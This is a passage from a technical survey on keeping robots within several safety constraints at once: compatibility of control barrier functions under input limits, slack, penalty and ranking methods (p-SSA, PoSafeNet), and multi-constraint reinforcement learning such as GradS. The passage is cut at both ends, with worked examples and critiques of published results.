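Cohen and colleagues use the test to prove that the constraints are always compatible in one common arrangement, where the system has as many limited quantities as action components and each quantity has an upper and a lower limit. The sensitivities of the different quantities must be linearly independent, which means the controller can adjust each quantity without disturbing the others. Then the only sensitivities that can cancel are those of the upper and lower limits on the same quantity. Adding those two constraints leaves a positive multiple of the distance between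 the limits, so the test succeeds.

Their example is a drone moving in a vertical plane with two inputs, total thrust and turning moment. It can keep its height and tilt within limits as long as the tilt stays below 90°. Adding limits on its horizontal position would make three limited quantities for two inputs, and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem also does not apply to the braking example, where one action affects two distances, or to the 33 voltages that Mylonas and colleagues controlled with ten action components. Such systems may still be safe, but the theorem cannot be used to prove it.

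The theorem also assumes that the action can be as large as necessary. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives conditions for limited actuators. The conditions require every pair of barrier functions to be non-interfering, meaning that the dot product of their sensitivities is never negative. Moving the action along one barrier's sensitivities then never worsens the other.

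Even non-interfering barriers can together require more force than the actuators can produce. Breeden and Panagou therefore design each barrier as if the actuators were weaker. If the controller can accelerate a vehicle moving in two dimensions by up to 1 m/s² in any direction, each barrier must work with at most 1/√2, or about 0.71 m/s². In the worst case, two barriers require pushes of this size at right angles, which add up to exactly 1 m/s². With m action components, the factor is 1/√m, so with 12 components each barrier could use only 29% of the system's real strength. This makes the filter cautious, but engineers can design the barriers one at a time and know that the program will have a solution.

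The shape of the permitted space determines whether the barriers for two walls interfere. Breeden and Panagou consider a vehicle heading into the corner between two walls. If the walls meet at 106°, their barriers do not interfere and the weaker-actuator rule is enough. If they meet at 77°, the barriers interfere, and the vehicle can reach a state in which it could avoid either wall but not both.

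An algorithm proposed for such cases searches for states where several barriers are active and no permitted action satisfies them all. It adds a new barrier that excludes a cluster of these states, then searches again. For the 77° corner, one extra barrier is enough, and it limits how fast the vehicle can head straight into the corner. In a simulation of a rotating body that must not point an instrument in two forbidden directions, the algorithm added two barriers. If the algorithm finishes, the filter always has a solution in the remaining states, but the algorithm may exclude every state.

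The same idea works in the braking example. The extra barrier is d + s minus the follower's stopping distance, a quantity that neither original constraint contains. It makes the vehicles start braking early enough for the one with weaker brakes.

### Predicting whether the constraints will stay compatible

Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how much room the constraints leave for a common solution. Their margin is

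maxₐ minᵢ (cᵢ + dᵢ · a),

where a ranges over the actions that the vehicle can take. It is zero or more exactly when one of these actions satisfies every constraint.

In the first example, a drone flies away from two radio stations and must stay within 500 m of both. It is 450 m from each, moves at 20.45 m/s, and can accelerate by up to 2 m/s² forwards or backwards and 2 m/s² sideways. The margin is 12.0 m/s², so an ordinary filter lets the drone keep accelerating. Half a second later, each constraint requires an acceleration of about 2.14 m/s² towards its station. With sideways thrust, the drone could reach 2.39 m/s² towards either station, but that thrust would push it away from the other. It can reach only 1.95 m/s² towards both at once, so the margin is −0.19 m/s².

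Yang and He prevent this by testing nine actions, ranging from the filter's choice to the action with the largest current margin. Their program predicts the state half a second after each action and recalculates the margin for that state. It selects the smallest change that keeps the predicted margin above a threshold, or the action with the largest predicted margin if no action does. The usual filter then checks the selected action. In the example, this left a margin of 1.46 at the next step.

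In another simulation, four drones had to reach a ship while staying within radio range. In all 20 runs, the ordinary filter had no solution left after 32 or 32.5 seconds. The new controller intervened one to two seconds earlier and completed all 20. In an easier version of the task, it never changed the ordinary filter's actions. The starting positions differed by only a few metres between runs, so the 20 runs are close to repetitions of one scenario. The method also looks only one step ahead and does not guarantee that later steps will have a solution. In the braking example, looking half a second ahead would reveal the conflict about 1.6 seconds after it became unavoidable.

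Yang and He calculate the margin from known equations, but a learned joint model could supply the sensitivities for the current state. Those sensitivities, the current readings, the limits and the bounds on the action are enough to calculate the current margin. Predicting the next margin also requires a model of the next state, because the sensitivities may differ there. Each further step adds prediction errors and more action sequences to consider.

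Another option is to learn joint feasibility directly. In *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions*, Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2023) sampled states near obstacles and solved the filter's program for one or more steps from each. They labelled each state by whether the program had a solution at every step, and trained a classifier on these labels. The filter then enforces the classifier's boundary as an additional barrier, and repeated training improves the boundary. This method requires knowing the shapes of the obstacles in advance, though not their positions. The added barrier does not exclude unsafe states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

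A joint model for many constraints would need an output of this kind in addition to its sensitivities. In the braking example, a network could predict perfectly how braking changes both distances and still contain no information about the follower's weak brakes. This output would also depend on the limits. If an operator raised the minimum gap, the sensitivities would stay the same, but some states would stop being jointly safe.

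The training data would have to change too. The 2018 safety layer was trained on single steps, which show only what one action did. A label for joint feasibility has to indicate whether any sequence of actions would have kept every constraint satisfied. Producing that label requires a simulator, a long-range model or a reachability calculation.

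## A humanoid among obstacles: what to do when no action meets every constraint

Even when a filter predicts conflicts well, the robot can reach a state in which no action satisfies every constraint, and the filter must still output an action. The simplest rule is to let the policy's own action through, but this removes all protection when the robot needs it most. The problem is worst for robots with many constraints in a small space. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) studies one such robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid that reaches between obstacles with both arms.

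### A constraint for every body part and obstacle

Chen and colleagues cover the G1 humanoid with 19 spheres and set one constraint for each pair of sphere and obstacle, so 50 obstacles produce 950 constraints. Some controllers instead treat the robot as one cylinder, but a cylinder wide enough for the arms could not reach into a cabinet. Another 29 constraints keep the robot's own parts from hitting one another, bringing the total to 979, but the controller can choose at most 20 speeds, 17 for the joints and three for the base. Merging the constraints into one signal, such as the smallest distance, would not be enough, because moving the nearest body part away from one obstacle can push another part into a different obstacle.

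The number of quantities to model grows much more slowly than the number of constraints. A distance's sensitivity to the joints depends only on the direction to the obstacle and on how the sphere's centre moves. The 19 centres have 57 coordinates, so 57 × 20 = 1,140 sensitivities are enough to calculate all 979 × 20 = 19,580 that the quadratic program uses. Chen and colleagues derive the 1,140 from the robot's geometry. A single model could learn them instead, and it would not need retraining when someone adds an obstacle.

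Each constraint applies only when a sphere is within 5 cm of an obstacle, or within 1 cm of another part of the robot. It then requires the distance to increase at a rate of at least 0.5 m/s. Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which these constraints can become infeasible. A collision may be unavoidable, for example if an obstacle moves towards a robot that cannot get out of the way. An arm may be in a pose from which the hand cannot move fast enough. The constraints may also contradict each other even though a safe movement exists.

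For example, suppose the robot's wrist is in a gap, 2 cm from a cabinet wall on its left and 2 cm from a person's arm on its right. If a is the wrist's velocity to the right, the wall constraint is a ≥ 0.5 and the arm constraint is a ≤ −0.5, so no velocity satisfies both. But the wrist could safely stay in the middle as it slides out of the gap.

Chen and colleagues consider it intractable to design hundreds of constraints that never conflict. They note that Breeden and Panagou's method took over 1,000 seconds for a four-dimensional problem with two constraints. But conflicts are more common on some robots than on others. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports no infeasible programs in practice, because the robot's upper body had more joints than its tasks needed.

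### The projected safe set algorithm

A slack is an extra variable, zero or positive, that measures how far the filter lets a constraint exceed its limit. The projected safe set algorithm (p-SSA) of Chen and colleagues uses slacks in two steps. The first step finds the smallest slacks that make the constraints feasible:

minimise ½ Σᵢ sᵢ² over a and s, subject to bᵢ + gᵢ · a ≤ Cᵢ + sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

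The action must also respect the joints' speed limits, which get no slack because the motors cannot exceed them. The proposed action a₀ plays no part in this step. The second step fixes the slacks at the values just found, sᵢ*, and solves the usual program with the loosened limits:

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² over a, subject to bᵢ + gᵢ · a ≤ Cᵢ + sᵢ*.

This program always has a solution, because the action from the first step satisfies it. If the original constraints are feasible, every slack is zero and the algorithm gives the ordinary correction.

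A positive slack doesn't always mean a collision. For the wrist, the first step minimises (0.5 − a)² + (a + 0.5)², which gives a = 0 and a slack of 0.5 for each constraint. Suppose the proposed action moves the wrist to the right at 0.3 m/s and out of the gap at 0.2 m/s. The second step reduces the sideways speed to zero and keeps the outward speed, so the wrist leaves the gap without touching anything.

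Chen and colleagues compared p-SSA with a simpler version, the relaxed safe set algorithm (r-SSA), which minimises the change in the action and the weighted squares of the slacks together. With a weight of 10, r-SSA would let the wrist drift towards the person's arm at 0.027 m/s and touch it after about 0.7 seconds. A larger weight reduces the drift, and in any state the action approaches that of p-SSA as the weight grows.

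The simulated robot had to move its wrists to a series of targets among 5, 10 or 50 spherical obstacles. Each of the eight tests ran for 2,000 steps, with fixed or moving obstacles and a fixed or movable base. For comparison, an ordinary filter passed the proposed action through whenever the program had no solution. Infeasible programs were more common with more obstacles, with moving obstacles and with a fixed base. The ordinary filter often encountered fewer infeasible programs than the other two methods, but only because the simulated obstacles were not solid, so the robot's arms swung through them into empty space, where few constraints applied.

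At the steps where the program had no solution, the ordinary filter's score for satisfying the constraints was close to zero. Both r-SSA and p-SSA did much better. Of the three, p-SSA violated the constraints least, but r-SSA often tracked the targets more closely than p-SSA. Chen and colleagues then tried 54 weights for r-SSA, from 1 to 900,000, and found that the best weight varied between tests. The advantage of p-SSA is that it matched the best trade-offs without any tuning. The measures did not include a count of collisions, so the results do not show how many p-SSA prevented.

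In the hardware test, an operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset moved both of the G1's arms inside a cabinet with a tight opening and deliberately gave risky commands. The filter stopped the arms from squeezing together near the cabinet and prevented collisions inside it, although it had to relax some constraints. The demonstration included no comparison or success rate. Chen and colleagues point out that once the filter relaxes a constraint, nothing bounds the violation, so the safety guarantee no longer holds.

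### Soft constraints and exact penalties

A constraint with a penalised slack is called a soft constraint. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues used soft constraints in the second version of their collision filter for three agents. Like r-SSA, the filter solves a single program, but it penalises the slacks themselves instead of their squares:

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ, subject to bᵢ + gᵢ · a ≤ Cᵢ + sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

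They used a weight of 1,000 for all six constraints (and left out the factor ½).

This linear penalty is exact, meaning that if the original program has a solution and each weight wᵢ is larger than its constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the soft program returns the same solution with every slack at zero. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues took this result from Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*.

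The pump from the first section shows why the multiplier matters. The proposed speed was 3, the temperature limit required at least 5, and the multiplier was 2, so near the limit, each degree of violation removed adds about 2 to the objective. With a weight of 1, the soft program returns a speed of 4 and leaves the temperature 1°F too high. With any weight above 2, it returns 5. A squared penalty of ½ws² instead leaves a violation of 2/(1 + w), which is small for a large w but never zero. Wu and Braatz (2024) note that a squared penalty recovers the original solution only with an infinite weight.

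The required weight can be large when constraints are nearly parallel. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 0.02, the exact correction changes the action by only 0.5, but both multipliers are 25. A filter with weights of 10 would change the action by 0.2 and leave signal 2 above its limit, even though some action satisfies both constraints. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues chose their weight by inspection because calculating the multipliers takes time.

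In 100 test episodes with random pushes, the trained agents collided about 1,500 times without a filter, 678 times with the ordinary filter and 41 times with the soft one. From unsafe starting positions, the numbers were about 1,387, 137 and 53. The soft filter helped because it kept correcting actions in states where the original program has no solution. Exact-penalty theory does not explain this improvement, because it covers only states where a solution exists, and there the two filters give the same action. However, the average reward during training from unsafe starts was lower with the soft filter (−136) than with the ordinary one (−84).

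When no action meets every constraint, linear and squared penalties distribute the violations differently. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom, taking feasible control problems and tightening one constraint until it conflicted with the others. The paper's solver, which uses linear penalties, violated only the tightened constraint. Two solvers with squared penalties violated 28 and 29 constraints. Squaring makes the penalty for a tiny violation almost zero, so these solvers spread the conflict over constraints that could have been met.

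Their solver is also fast enough for a robot that needs a new action every millisecond. It averaged 54 microseconds when starting from the previous solution, while one standard solver took over 90 milliseconds to detect that no solution existed. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) add linear slacks to the safety constraints of a real G1 and describe the resulting guarantees as soft.

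### Ranked constraints

Some constraints matter more than others. Weights can express this, but Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* that weights cannot enforce a strict order of importance. Their method solves one quadratic program per rank. The first minimises the violation of the top-ranked constraints. Each later program does the same for its own rank, choosing only among actions that do no worse on the higher ranks. p-SSA's two steps work the same way, with all the safety constraints in the first rank and the proposed action in the second.

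Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm that a person holds by a handle. Joint limits and collision avoidance must always hold. The lower priorities are, in order, the arm's behaviour at the handle, a limit on its kinetic energy, and the movement of its other joints. The behaviour at the handle is a performance goal, but it ranks above the energy limit, which is a safety constraint, because the researchers consider a brief excess of energy tolerable. If the constraints that must always hold conflict with one another, the program still has no solution.

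The table applies equal slack, weighted slack and strict ranking to the wrist in the gap. A constraint's slack is how far the wrist's speed away from the obstacle falls below 0.5 m/s. Like p-SSA, each method minimises squared slacks before taking the proposed action into account. Weighted slack counts the person's arm four times as much as the wall, and strict ranking puts the arm first.

| Method | Speed to the right | Slack for the wall | Slack for the arm | First contact |
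|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slack | 0 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Weighted slack | −0.3 m/s | 0.8 | 0.2 | wall, after 0.07 s |
| Strict ranking | −0.5 m/s | 1.0 | 0 | wall, after 0.04 s |

Strict ranking fully satisfies the arm's constraint but drives the wrist into the wall, although standing still would have avoided hitting either the arm or the wall. This happens because the arm's constraint, as written, requires more than avoiding contact, and the ranking enforces all of it. An equal linear penalty would do worse here. The two slacks add up to 1 at every speed from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s, so the soft program would keep the proposed 0.3 m/s and the wrist would hit the person's arm.

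Ranking is more useful when the robot has to break one of its limits. Morton and colleagues simulate a robot in a corner with an obstacle coming towards it. The robot collides with the obstacle if the walls have larger weights, and leaves its permitted area if the obstacle has the larger weight.

### PoSafeNet: ranking only some of the constraints

A complete ranking forces a designer to put one limit above another even when they are equally important, such as the left and right edges of a lane. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) uses a partial order, in which the designer ranks some pairs of constraints and leaves others unranked. Its safety layer corrects the proposed action for one constraint at a time, from the lowest rank to the highest, using the same one-constraint formula as the 2018 layer. The last correction always holds, so the top-ranked constraint is satisfied if it is the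 only one at that rank. Constraints that are not ranked against each other can be corrected in more than one order. The policy network has several outputs, each with its own proposed action and correction order, and is trained to choose one or average them.

The layer always returns an action, but it can violate a constraint unnecessarily. In the two-constraint example from the quadrotor section, if the first constraint ranks higher, the layer corrects for it last and stops at (0.1, 0.4). This violates the second constraint, although (0.1, 0.2) satisfies both. Wong and colleagues prove that only a correction for a higher-ranked constraint can break one the layer already enforced, provided that unranked constraints do not interfere. Their proof does not show that the violation was necessary.

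One test of PoSafeNet used a simulated two-link arm whose joint limits outrank obstacle avoidance. The policy learned by imitating a controller that ignored the joint limits. In 100 noisy runs, PoSafeNet never broke a joint limit, and the tip of the arm never entered the obstacle. BarrierNet, an earlier network with a quadratic program as its last layer, also respected the joint limits when it had slack, but its arm entered the obstacle. Because PoSafeNet met both requirements in every run, this test does not show how it behaves when it cannot meet both.

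In the driving test, a simulated car had to pass two parked vehicles using only camera images, and avoiding collisions took priority over staying in the lane. Each row of the table covers 100 runs.

| Method | Runs with a crash | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| PoSafeNet, average of several orders | 0% | 20% |
| PoSafeNet, one learned order | 0% | 37% |
| PoSafeNet, order fixed by hand | 0% | 32% |
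| PoSafeNet, lane keeping ranked above collisions | 59% | 0% |
| BarrierNet, no ranking | 100% | 0% |

The correct ranking prevented every crash, but the car spent between a fifth and more than a third of its time outside the lane. Some of this was probably unavoidable, since a parked vehicle could block most of the lane, but the large difference between the first two rows suggests that some was avoidable. A low rank limits what a constraint can override, but not how often the filter may violate it. Wong and colleagues add that the driving task may not meet the conditions of their proof, so the safety results for that task are only empirical.

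### Who chooses, and what the operator can see

Reversing the ranking in the driving test caused crashes in 59% of runs, so a designer's mistake can matter more than the choice of method. Wong and colleagues leave it to future work to learn the ranking from data. Chen and colleagues gave every constraint the same weight. That is easy to defend when every slack is a speed in metres per second, but not when the signals have different units, as in a cooling plant. They suggest larger weights for powerful limbs but did not test them.

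Morton and colleagues recommend a weight of about 1,000 for robot control, and the multipliers in their tests were often 1 or less. Very large weights cause numerical problems. Linear weights also add up, which matters when a robot has hundreds of constraints. Twenty constraints with a weight of 1 that all push in the same direction can outweigh one with a weight of 10. Strict ranking prevents lower-priority constraints from outweighing a higher one in this way. A simpler option is to give slack to only some constraints. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) gives slack only to the constraint that protects the person's hand, so that constraint is relaxed first.

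Methods with slack calculate which constraints the filter has relaxed and by how much, which an operator would want to know. In Morton and colleagues' solver, a relaxed constraint is also easy to recognise because its multiplier equals its weight. Chen and colleagues draw a purple line between the two bodies whose constraint p-SSA has relaxed, and the operator's headset highlights the obstacles that triggered the filter. Squared slacks can make such a display hard to interpret, since a single conflict may show up as 28 relaxed constraints. PoSafeNet calculates no slacks, so a designer would have to check its final action against every constraint to find the violations.

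An ordinary filter at least makes conflicts between constraints hard to overlook. In the cooling plants, such conflicts led the engineers to revise the constraints. A soft filter would have kept running, and the engineers might not have noticed the conflicts without a record of the slacks. Even that record can miss violations if the sensitivities come from a learned model, because a slack of zero means only that the predicted signal is within its limit.

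## Training one policy under constraints that pull against each other

A filter has less to correct if the policy has already learned to stay within the limits. The usual training method, the Lagrangian approach from the first section, scales each cost by a multiplier and subtracts it from the reward. With several constraints, the result depends on how their effects on the policy's weights combine.

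### One multiplier for each constraint

Write θ for the policy's weights, J_r(θ) for its expected total reward, Jᵢ(θ) for its expected total cost on constraint i, and dᵢ for that constraint's budget. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(θ, λ) = J_r(θ) − Σᵢ λᵢ ( Jᵢ(θ) − dᵢ ).

Training alternates between two updates, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives for the case of one constraint:

θ ← θ + η_θ ∇L and λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ + η_λ ( Jᵢ(θ) − dᵢ ) ).

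The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which small changes to the weights raise L fastest, and the two η values set the step sizes. With a budget of 5, an average cost of 8 and η_λ = 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.3. If the average cost then drops to 3, the multiplier falls by 0.2.

The gradient of L equals ∇J_r − Σᵢ λᵢ∇Jᵢ, so each constraint adds one vector to the update, scaled by that constraint's multiplier.

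The multipliers react late. Each one keeps rising until its cost is back within budget and then stays high for a while, so the policy swings between unsafe and overcautious behaviour. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a temporary boost to the multiplier during a violation. The boost is a fraction of the excess cost divided by the squared length of its gradient, which is the formula of the 2018 safety layer applied to the policy's weights instead of the action. On four navigation tasks with one cost each, CSPO earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. The paper also gives a version for many constraints, which sums a separate boost for each, but leaves it to future work. Like the 2018 formula, this version doesn't account for each boost's effect on the other constraints.

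One multiplier per constraint is enough only because the limit applies to an average. As *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a limit that must hold in every state would in theory need a multiplier for each state, and a continuous system has infinitely many states.

### Redundant, conflicting and independent constraints

*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classifies pairs of constraints by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, ∇Jᵢ and ∇Jⱼ. Two constraints are redundant if the cosine is at least κ, conflicting if it is at most −σ, and independent if it is close to zero. The designer chooses the thresholds κ and σ.

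Suppose a policy has two weights, both multipliers are 1, and the first cost has the gradient (1, 0). The last column of the table shows how fast each cost falls, per unit of step size, when training moves the weights against the sum of the two gradients.

| Relation | Gradient of second cost | Cosine | Sum of gradients | Fall in each cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 |
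| Independent | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Conflicting | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 |

In the conflicting case, both costs fall, but only a ninth as fast as in the redundant case. If the second multiplier rises to 2, the sum becomes (−0.6, 1.2), so the second cost falls by 1.2 but the first rises by 0.6.

Redundant constraints cause the opposite problem. Two copies of one constraint have two multipliers that rise together, so the total penalty grows twice as fast as it would for one. In principle the multipliers can settle at half their usual size, but until then the policy may become too cautious. Yao and colleagues likewise say that averaging all the gradients should eventually lead to the best policy, and that the harm comes from how the policy explores while it learns.

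The paper's example is a car that must stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation shown, lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, while lane keeping conflicts with the minimum speed. These relations depend on the current policy and can change during training.

Constraints with conflicting gradients can still be met together, unlike the limits on drones in close traffic that no action could satisfy. Suppose a robot drives too fast on half of its route and too slowly on the other half. Raising its speed everywhere helps it meet the lower limit but worsens its violation of the upper one, yet a steady speed between the two limits would satisfy both.

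### How GradS chooses a gradient

Yao and colleagues call their method gradient shaping, or GradS. It replaces the sum Σᵢ λᵢ∇Jᵢ with a single vector, which the training program finds in five steps:

1. It puts the N constraints in random order.
2. It starts a candidate set with the gradient of the first constraint, λ₁∇J₁.
3. It goes through the other constraints in order. If a constraint's cosine with every member of the set lies between −σ and κ, its gradient joins the set. Otherwise the program skips that constraint for this update.
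4. It picks one gradient from the set at random, with equal probabilities.
5. It multiplies this gradient by m/N, where m is the number of gradients in the set.

For example, a robot might have limits on high speed, low speed and leaving an area, with gradients of (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) respectively. All the multipliers are 1, and both thresholds are 0.7. The two speed gradients have a cosine of −1, so only one of them can be in the set. The area gradient has cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 with them, so it is always included. The set therefore has two members, and the program multiplies its choice by ⅔.

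Yao and colleagues compare GradS with three simpler rules. The table shows the vector that each rule produces in this example.

| Rule | Constraint part of the update |
|---|---|
| Use all constraints | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Pick one at random | (1, 0), (−1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8), each a third of the time |
| Pick the most violated | the gradient of the constraint furthest over its budget |
| GradS | (0.4, 0.53) half of the time, (0.67, 0) or (−0.67, 0) a quarter each |

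When the program uses all the constraints, the two speed gradients cancel, so neither speed limit affects the update. With GradS they also cancel on average, but each update can still move the speed in one direction. Yao and colleagues argue that this randomness helps the policy escape poor solutions.

The random rule is their adaptation of an earlier method called CRPO, and GradS becomes identical to it when no pair of constraints crosses a threshold. The rule that picks the most violated constraint depends on units because it compares raw excesses. A constraint that exceeds a budget of 25 by 3 takes precedence over one that exceeds a budget of 1 by 2.

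GradS also weakens the penalty when many constraints are redundant. With ten copies of one constraint, it uses a tenth of one gradient per update, whereas summing the constraint gradients would use all ten. The multipliers have to grow to compensate.

Another weakness is that the published steps compare all the constraints, including those the policy already satisfies. A satisfied constraint with a multiplier of zero can enter the set first and keep out a violated one that conflicts with it. If the program then picks the satisfied constraint, that update uses only the reward.

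### The error from discarded constraints

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared length of the vector that GradS uses, written v here:

E‖v‖² ≤ ( V₀ − V* )/(Tα) + B²( E[N_R] + E[N_C] ) + αB²L/2.

V₀ is the cost at the start of training, and V* is the lowest achievable cost. T is the number of updates, and α is the learning rate. No constraint gradient is longer than B, and L limits how quickly the gradients change. N_R and N_C are the numbers of redundant and conflicting constraints that GradS discards in an update.

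The first term shrinks as training continues, and the last shrinks with a smaller learning rate, but neither change shrinks the middle term. If GradS discards one constraint per update on average, the middle term alone is B². Apart from the multipliers, which the bound leaves out, the squared length of v can never exceed B² anyway, because v is one constraint gradient multiplied by at most 1. The bound then adds nothing to what the proof already assumed. This is the case in the robot example above, where GradS discards exactly one constraint in every update.

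Even a tight bound would not show that the policy meets its limits. A small gradient means only that small changes to the weights barely affect the cost, which can be true even when the cost is far over its limit. The analysis also leaves out the reward. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) pursues a stronger guarantee, that every policy during training satisfies several constraints on expected total cost. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and that probability depends on how many episodes the program can collect.

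### Two and three constraints on simulated robots

In the main experiments, a simulated ball, car or drone earns reward for following a circular path. One cost counts the steps it spends outside a boundary, and another counts the steps above a maximum speed. The harder version adds a third cost for steps below a minimum speed. Yao and colleagues expected the boundary and maximum-speed constraints to be redundant, because a fast robot is more likely to leave the area. They expected the two speed limits to conflict.

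The experiments combined each rule with four reinforcement-learning algorithms: DDPG, soft actor-critic, PPO and trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Each result is an average over five training runs and 20 test episodes. The normalised cost is the worst constraint's total cost divided by its budget, so a value above 1 is a violation.

Several averages in Yao and colleagues' paper do not match their individual results. For example, they report an average reward of 504 for the random rule on the ball with three constraints, but the four individual results average 696. The table therefore gives averages recalculated from the individual results, with reward first and normalised cost second.

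| Robot and constraints | GradS | All constraints | One at random | Most violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2 | 250 / 1.10 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 |
| Car, 2 | 217 / 1.11 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 |
| Drone, 2 | 367 / 0.92 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 |
| Ball, 3 | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
| Car, 3 | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 |

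With three constraints, GradS was the only rule with an average cost below 1 for the ball and the car, and it earned much more reward than the rule that used all the constraints. The random rule earned the most reward but exceeded the limits by a wide margin. Yao and colleagues suggest that it picks the more common type of constraint too often and neglects the others.

The advantage of GradS depends heavily on the algorithm. For the ball with three constraints, soft actor-critic trained with all the constraints earned almost no reward (0.06) at a cost of 3.57, while soft actor-critic with GradS earned 253 at a cost of 0.14. With DDPG, training with all the constraints earned 355 and GradS earned 395, both at a cost of 1.04. Leaving out soft actor-critic raises the average cost of GradS from 0.77 to 0.98.

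With two constraints, the benefit of GradS over using all the constraints was mainly a higher reward. It was not safer, staying within the cost limit in 5 of the 12 combinations of robot and algorithm, compared with 7 for using all the constraints. With three constraints, GradS stayed within the limit in 6 of the 8 combinations for the ball and the car, while using all the constraints did so in none.

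Yao and colleagues also tested two robots that drive to a goal among obstacles, training them only with PPO. With two constraints, the simpler robot earned a reward of 16.7 with GradS, compared with 1.5 when using both constraints. For the car with two constraints, the random rule was slightly better than GradS on both reward and cost. With three constraints, GradS kept the car within its limits, but the car earned almost no reward (2.2, with a standard deviation of 5.2).

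To test more constraints, the team added boundaries and speed limits to the ball task, with values close to the existing ones. GradS performed about equally well as the number grew. Using all the constraints, or only the most violated one, did not produce safe policies, and the random rule again earned a high reward but broke the limits. This is good evidence that GradS can handle many nearly identical constraints, but the task still contains only three kinds, far fewer than the 11 that Kim and colleagues used for walking robots.

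Each cost is also either 0 or 1 at each step, so slight speeding counts as much as extreme speeding. Because the limits apply to averages, GradS cannot guarantee that any particular step is safe.

### Measuring conflict by how the policy changes

*LOCU* criticises GradS for measuring angles between raw gradients, which don't account for some weights affecting the robot's actions much more than others. The natural gradient accounts for this by multiplying each raw gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F, which measures how strongly changes in the weights alter the policy's action probabilities.

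The two measures can give different results. Suppose two costs have the gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0 and GradS treats them as independent. If F has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the second weight affects the actions far more than changing the first. A step limited to a small change in the policy must then mostly change the first weight, where the two gradients have opposite signs. The cosine between the natural gradients, measured with F, is −0.98.

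Unlike GradS, this method keeps a constraint even if it resembles or opposes another. It looks for the change in the policy's weights that raises the reward most, subject to a linear inequality for each constraint and a limit on how far the policy may move. This problem is close to the safety filter's, with policy weights in place of actions. The method drops a constraint only if its gradient is almost zero or if no permitted step could reach its limit. It merges nearly parallel gradients when choosing coordinates for the calculation, but still enforces each constraint separately.

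If the policy already violates several constraints, the program looks for a direction that reduces all the violations. It takes the shortest weighted average of the cost gradients and moves against it. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (−1.6, 1.2), this average is about (0.18, 0.38). Moving against it lowers both costs, whereas moving against the plain sum raised the first one.

In tests on the circle tasks, PPO did not learn to follow the path reliably with or without GradS. The setup differed from Yao and colleagues', including the rule for updating the multipliers, but the result suggests that GradS does not remove the need for tuning. The new method satisfied every limit. Its reward fell by about 21% when the researchers tightened the speed limits, and by about the same amount when they added near-copies of constraints. The other methods lost 26–49% of their reward with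 tighter speed limits and 13–32% with the near-copies, often with violations.

The test with six constraints on the two-legged robot Cassie is more demanding because it combines different kinds of constraints, covering balance, height, foot timing, speed, contact with hazards and energy use. At first, the robot exceeded its limits on tilt and height about 30 times over, and a rival method based on a quadratic program then put too little weight on the constraints that most needed correction. A standard solver helped only partly, although it reported an inaccurate solution in just 2 of about 24,900 updates. It came much closer to the new method's results when it used the same coordinates as that method, so the formulation of the problem mattered more than the choice of solver. There is still no proof that training as a whole converges with the new method.

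### Conflict between reward and safety

Many recent methods address a different conflict, between reward and cost. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "gradient conflict" to mean that a step that raises the reward also raises the cost. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) resolve this conflict for one cost by adjusting the robot's exploratory actions during data collection instead of adjusting the policy's weights.

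Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, start from several constraints but merge them first. A smooth maximum combines the violations in state x into a score s(x) between 0 and 1. A network then learns the long-term risk F, which satisfies

F(x) = s(x) + γ( 1 − s(x) ) E[ F(x′) ],

where x′ is the next state and γ the discount. With exact calculations, F is zero only if the policy will never break a constraint from that state. This is stricter than a budget for average cost.

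Let u be the direction in weight space that raises the reward fastest and v the direction that lowers the risk fastest. If they conflict, the program removes from each the part that opposes the other, as PCGrad does:

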